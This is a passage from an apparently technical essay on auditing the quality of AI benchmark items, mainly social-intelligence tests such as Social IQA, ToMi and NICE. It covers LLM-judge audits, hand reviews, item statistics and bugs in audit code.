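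Lucky guesses make the 23% figure hard to interpret. A model that has no idea what the question was will still pick the right one of three options a third of the time, and BenchMarker will count each correct guess as evidence of a shortcut. If three models guess independently, a majority will be right on 26% of such items, and if they tend to guess alike, the figure approaches 33%. Leaving out the first group in the table, the models solved 23 of the remaining 71 percentage points, or 32%, which is within the range that guessing could produce. If the 7-point difference is real, some of the flags must be too, but we can't tell how many.

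A fairer measure would use only the items where the models failed to guess the question, and compare how often they chose the correct option with how often they chose each distractor. If they chose all three options equally often, there would be no evidence of a shortcut.

### Writing errors and rankings

The writing rules produced many more flags. The average Social IQA item broke about five of the 19 rules, and 95% of items broke at least two. These are the rates for some of the rules:

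| Problem | Share of Social IQA items |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary information | 80.5% |
| Problem not fully stated in the question | 76.6% |
| Unclear language | 56.1% |
| Options of different lengths | 45.0% |
| Logical cues in the options | 40.8% |
| Implausible distractors | 40.5% |
| More than one best answer | 31.8% |

Models averaged 79% on items that broke two or more rules and 97% on the rest. The second figure comes from only about 50 items, but the gap is too large to be chance. The gap doesn't prove that bad writing caused the errors, because items about simple situations are probably easier both to write well and to answer.

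The judges may also have helped create the gap. If an item confuses a model, the model will tend to flag it when judging and answer it incorrectly when tested. Removing the flagged items would then remove the judge's own wrong answers.

Across all 12 benchmarks in the audit, removing the shortcut items left the order of the ten models unchanged. Removing the items with two or more writing errors moved some models by up to two places, more than removing the same number of items at random did. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, but it had also been the judge for seven of the 19 rules, and it led GPT-5 by only 0.3 points. Repeating the comparison with judges from a model family that isn't being ranked would show whether Gemini's rise was related to its role as judge.

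The combined ranking also says little about social benchmarks, since 95% of Social IQA's items drop out.

### When exam rules don't suit stories

Two errors are easy to accumulate when there are 19 rules. If a judge wrongly fails a good item on each rule with probability f, and these mistakes are independent, the chance that the item appears to break at least two rules is

1 − (1 − f)¹⁹ − 19f(1 − f)¹⁸

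This is 25% when f = 5% and 58% when f = 10%. But mistakes alone can't explain Social IQA's 95% failure rate, because the same judges failed only 25% of the items from the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

Another reason is that some rules were never meant for stories. Balepur and colleagues give a Social IQA item as an example of unnecessary information. In it, Alex took Sasha's daughter to the playground, and "the two were good friends in the same class". The question is what Sasha will want to do next. The friendship isn't needed to answer, but real social situations are full of such details, and choosing the relevant ones is part of understanding people.

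The rule would be harmful in a false-belief story. Sally will look in the basket whether or not Anne moves the marble, so a strict editor could delete the move as unnecessary. The item would then no longer test whether the reader can separate Sally's belief from the marble's real location.

The rule against repeating words needs similar care. The correct option, "basket," appears in Sally's story, but "box" does too, so the repetition doesn't reveal the answer. For social items, the useful version of the rule is that the correct option shouldn't repeat more of the story than the distractors do.

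Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that some rules don't apply everywhere, but they kept all 19 because their benchmarks were general. Anyone auditing a social benchmark should report the results for each rule separately. A builder can reasonably ignore a high rate of unnecessary information, but if the judge is right that 31.8% of items have more than one best answer, that is a serious problem.

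### Reading every item by hand

Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025), in *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, had people do the reading. Two researchers reviewed all 1,954 items in Social IQA's development set under the supervision of a third. They found flaws in 576, or 29.5%:

- 85 had structural flaws, such as duplicate options or broken sentences.
- 361 had semantic flaws, such as an action assigned to the wrong person or several equally good answers.
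- 130 had pragmatic flaws, such as options that no reasonable person would consider.

This 29.5% is far below BenchMarker's 95%, although both audits covered the same development set. The reviewers looked for defects that undermine an item, whereas the 19 rules also cover features that are merely undesirable. Palta and colleagues found that plausibility ratings disagreed with the gold label for a somewhat smaller share of items, 22.4%, but such a disagreement is not the same as a visible flaw. Mousavi and colleagues report no agreement coefficient for the two reviewers, so we don't know how much the count depends on who reviewed the items.

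They also audited two theory-of-mind tests. ToMi uses computer-generated stories like Sally's, with six questions per story. In a batch of 100 stories, 50 of the 600 questions (8.3%) had wrong gold labels. Software had also labeled some false-belief stories as true-belief ones and mixed up the characters' roles. FauxPas-EAI has 44 stories, half of which contain a faux pas, and four of them were flawed.

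The researchers removed the flawed items from Social IQA and FauxPas-EAI and corrected those in ToMi. They then compared models' scores on the original and cleaned versions.

| Model | Social IQA | ToMi | FauxPas-EAI, single questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 56% to 63% | 47% to 69% | 60% to 59% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% to 80% | 67% to 73% | 75% to 75% |
| GPT-4 | 81% to 90% | 70% to 85% | 82% to 84% |
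| o1 | 80% to 92% | 76% to 86% | 70% to 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% to 79% | 68% to 81% | 61% to 60% |

The Social IQA figures imply that GPT-4 got about 60% of the removed items right and o1 about 51%. On these items, a model that reasons better doesn't necessarily agree more with the gold label. GPT-4 was a point ahead of o1 before cleaning and two points behind afterward.

Some of the increase may come from how the researchers looked for flaws. They investigated cases in which a model seemed to lose credit for a reasonable answer. If reviewers look harder at items that models miss, they will find more flaws there, and removing those items will raise scores even if other items are equally flawed. Reviewers who don't know the models' answers would avoid this problem.

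The cleaned score also needs a new human baseline. Mousavi and colleagues describe o1's 92% as above human accuracy, but the human figure of 87% is for the uncleaned development set, and people would presumably also do better without the flawed items.

On ToMi, changes in scoring contributed to the gains. The original method compares a model's answer with the gold label letter by letter, so if the label is "basket" and the model names the room the basket is in, the answer counts as wrong. About 30% of the answers marked incorrect had this mismatch, and the researchers adjusted the scoring to allow for it.

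Scoring can distort results even if every item is sound. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) reports that letting a model see all three Social IQA options together, instead of considering each separately, raised scores by up to 24%. An item audit can't catch this, because the items are identical in both runs.

### What repairs changed

Balepur's team also ran BenchMarker on benchmarks that other researchers had already repaired. One was GoldenSwag, the cleaned subset of HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark whose distractors came from adversarial filtering. The cleaning reduced the share of items with several correct answers from 18% to 4% and the share with options of different lengths from 52% to 43%, but the share with grammatical mismatches rose from 68% to 79%.

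Balepur and colleagues describe the mismatches as errors that the repair added. But GoldenSwag is a subset, so its builders could have raised the mismatch rate without adding any errors, by removing a larger share of the grammatical items than of the others. Anyone who filters a benchmark should therefore check the rates of all known flaws afterward, not just the one the filter targets.

MMLU-Pro, by contrast, added new model-written distractors. Models averaged 79% on the original MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. BenchMarker's judges found implausible distractors in 17% of the new items, up from 7%, and distractors that were correct in 22%, up from 10%. In one item about how much an element's atomic number changes, the gold label is "zero" and a new distractor is "does not change".

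When an item has a second correct option, even a perfect reasoner will be marked wrong half the time on average. The rise from 10% to 22% could therefore account for about 6 of the 16 percentage points by which accuracy fell, making the benchmark look harder without making it a better test.

Asking a model to repair items has similar risks. The team asked GPT-5.2 to rewrite items from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and gave it the writing errors that BenchMarker had found. The share of items with two or more errors fell from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the rewritten items had a new error. As with altered stories, new readers should answer the rewritten items before anyone uses them.

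### Difficulty and discrimination

Item-writing rules apply to the text of an item. Item statistics use the pattern of right and wrong answers, so they can reveal a bad item that looks fine to a reader.

The simplest two item statistics are difficulty and discrimination. Difficulty is the share of test takers who get an item right, so a high value means an easy item. Discrimination measures whether strong test takers do better on the item than weak ones. One way to compute it is to rank test takers by total score, split them into halves, and subtract the lower half's accuracy on the item from the upper half's.

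Here is an example with invented results for six models, ranked by their scores on a much larger benchmark:

| Item | Three strongest models | Three weakest models | Difficulty | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remy at the hotel | 3 right | 3 right | 1.00 | 0 |
| Alex's spill | 3 right | 2 right | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Sally watches through the window | 3 right | 1 right | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Ash's test | 1 right | 2 right | 0.50 | −0.33 |
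| Isabella's trip | 0 right | 2 right | 0.33 | −0.67 |

Remy's item doesn't help compare these models, because they all get it right. Sally's item separates them best. The two negative values are warning signs, because strong models shouldn't do worse than weak ones. They belong to Ash's test and Isabella's trip, which both have doubtful gold labels.

Six models are too few for these values to be reliable. With three models in each half and a difficulty of 0.5, the standard error of the discrimination is 0.41, so −0.33 could easily be noise. With 50 models in each half, the standard error would be 0.1 if the models' answers were independent, but models from the same family make similar mistakes, so the real error would be larger.

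Item response theory estimates the same two properties while allowing for how able each test taker is. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test taker's ability, b the item's difficulty and a its discrimination. Here a high b means a hard item. A test taker whose ability equals b has a 50% chance of being right, and a larger a makes the probability rise more steeply around that point.

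Balepur and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to their results. On Social IQA, the average discrimination was 1.24 for flawed items (those with two or more writing errors) and 1.41 for the rest. Raising ability from half a unit below b to half a unit above it would increase accuracy by 30 percentage points on flawed items and 34 on the others. Balepur and colleagues write that flawed items discriminate better, but their figures show the opposite, both on Social IQA and on average across the benchmarks. The Social IQA difference is weak evidence either way, because it comes from ten models and about 50 unflawed items.

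Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab used item statistics to find invalid questions in GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Human annotators had already identified 88 invalid questions among 997. Three measures from testing theory worked better than simpler methods at flagging these questions, but no single measure flagged them all. The researchers therefore use the statistics to choose which questions a language model and human experts will review.

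That division of work suits social benchmarks too, because a sound item can have an unusual statistic. For example, the stories with transparent containers that Shapira and colleagues tested would have had strongly negative discrimination, because an early GPT-4 did far worse on them than an older model. Deleting them for that reason would have removed the evidence of template matching.

Shortcuts can also make a flawed item look excellent. If stronger models are better at guessing from the options, an item whose options give away the answer will have high discrimination. Auditors should therefore also compute item statistics from a run without the story. An item that separates strong from weak models equally well in both runs is probably measuring something other than their understanding of the story.

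### Measurement principles from the start

Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, tried to prevent such problems by designing a social-intelligence benchmark the way psychologists design a test. They first defined what they wanted to measure, drafting a framework from a literature review and interviews with ten experts. Then 16 experts rated the draft. The final version divides social intelligence into 11 dimensions, such as communication and moral judgment, and 34 narrower abilities called facets.

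Two researchers then wrote 137 items set in Chinese contexts, each aimed at one facet. Twelve evaluators who had not written any items rated them from 1 to 5 on reliability (whether the wording and answer were clear), validity (whether the item matched its facet) and neutrality (whether it avoided biased assumptions). Items that scored below 3.5 on any of the three were revised until they passed.

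The test taker ranks three responses from best to worst and gets credit only if the whole order is correct, so blind guessing scores 1/6 (16.7%). Ranking can expose errors that an item asking only for the best response would miss. In one item about a first meeting, all the models and people identified the best response. While 71% of people ranked "bowing at 180 degrees" as the worst, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked it second every time, and GPT-5.5 explained that it was a sign of politeness.

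Five models averaged 75.1% on the benchmark, compared with 70.4% for 14 people. People did clearly better only on the communication dimension, where they scored 51.8% and the models scored 42.8%. Qi and colleagues interpret this gap as a specific weakness in the models, but the dimension has only 12 items, so the standard error of one model's score is about 14 points. The statistical comparison also counts three runs of each model as separate test takers, although the runs mostly gave the same results. Conclusions about single facets are weaker still, because each facet has only about four items.

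On the communication items, people's complete rankings matched the experts' only about half the time. Either the items are hard, or educated native speakers disagree with the experts about what is appropriate. Publishing how people ranked each item would help show which explanation is right.

The evaluators' ratings also don't test for shortcuts. A 180-degree bow would look like the worst response to almost any situation, so a guesser could place it last without reading the scenario. That leaves two possible orders and raises the expected score from 16.7% to 50%. Careful definitions and expert reviews clarify what a score is supposed to mean, but the builder still needs to run the test with the scenario withheld.

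### Errors in the audit itself

Audits of the same benchmark can disagree even if they use the same judge. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 HellaSwag validation items, and flagged 8.0% as having several correct options. BenchMarker also used Gemini 2.5 Flash for this rule, and flagged 18% of a sample of 1,000. Sampling error is only about one percentage point, so most of the difference must come from the judge's instructions and examples.

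Software bugs can do more damage because they can't be detected from the final numbers. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe the bugs they found while testing whether small changes to items affected two models' answers on five safety benchmarks. In one case, their program changed the style of the option labels, but the scoring code built its own prompt and ignored the change. As a result, every "changed" item on two benchmarks was identical to the original, and the models would have appeared perfectly stable.

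Another program, which extracted answers from models' text, could read only 44% of one model's TruthfulQA answers and counted the rest as wrong. The researchers introduced a third bug while fixing an earlier one, and noticed it only when they inspected the probabilities behind individual scores.

None of the study's ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six proposed audit checks, but none could have, because two of the checks were not yet in place. The study shows that such bugs happen, but it does not show how common they are or whether the five benchmarks are valid.

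An auditor can test for these problems by planting known flaws. For a social benchmark, this could mean taking 100 items that several people have approved, giving half of them a wrong gold label or a second correct option, and running the audit on all 100. If s is the share of planted flaws that the audit catches, f the share of good items that it flags, and r the share that it flags in the real benchmark, the estimated share of flawed items is

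π = (r − f)/(s − f)

Suppose the audit catches 45 of the 50 planted flaws but also flags 10 of the 50 good items. If it then flags 30% of the real benchmark, the estimated share of flawed items is (0.30 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or about 14%. This assumes that real flaws are as easy to catch as planted ones. If real flaws are subtler, the audit catches a smaller share of them and the estimate is too low, so the planted flaws should be copies of mistakes that reviewers have found in real items.
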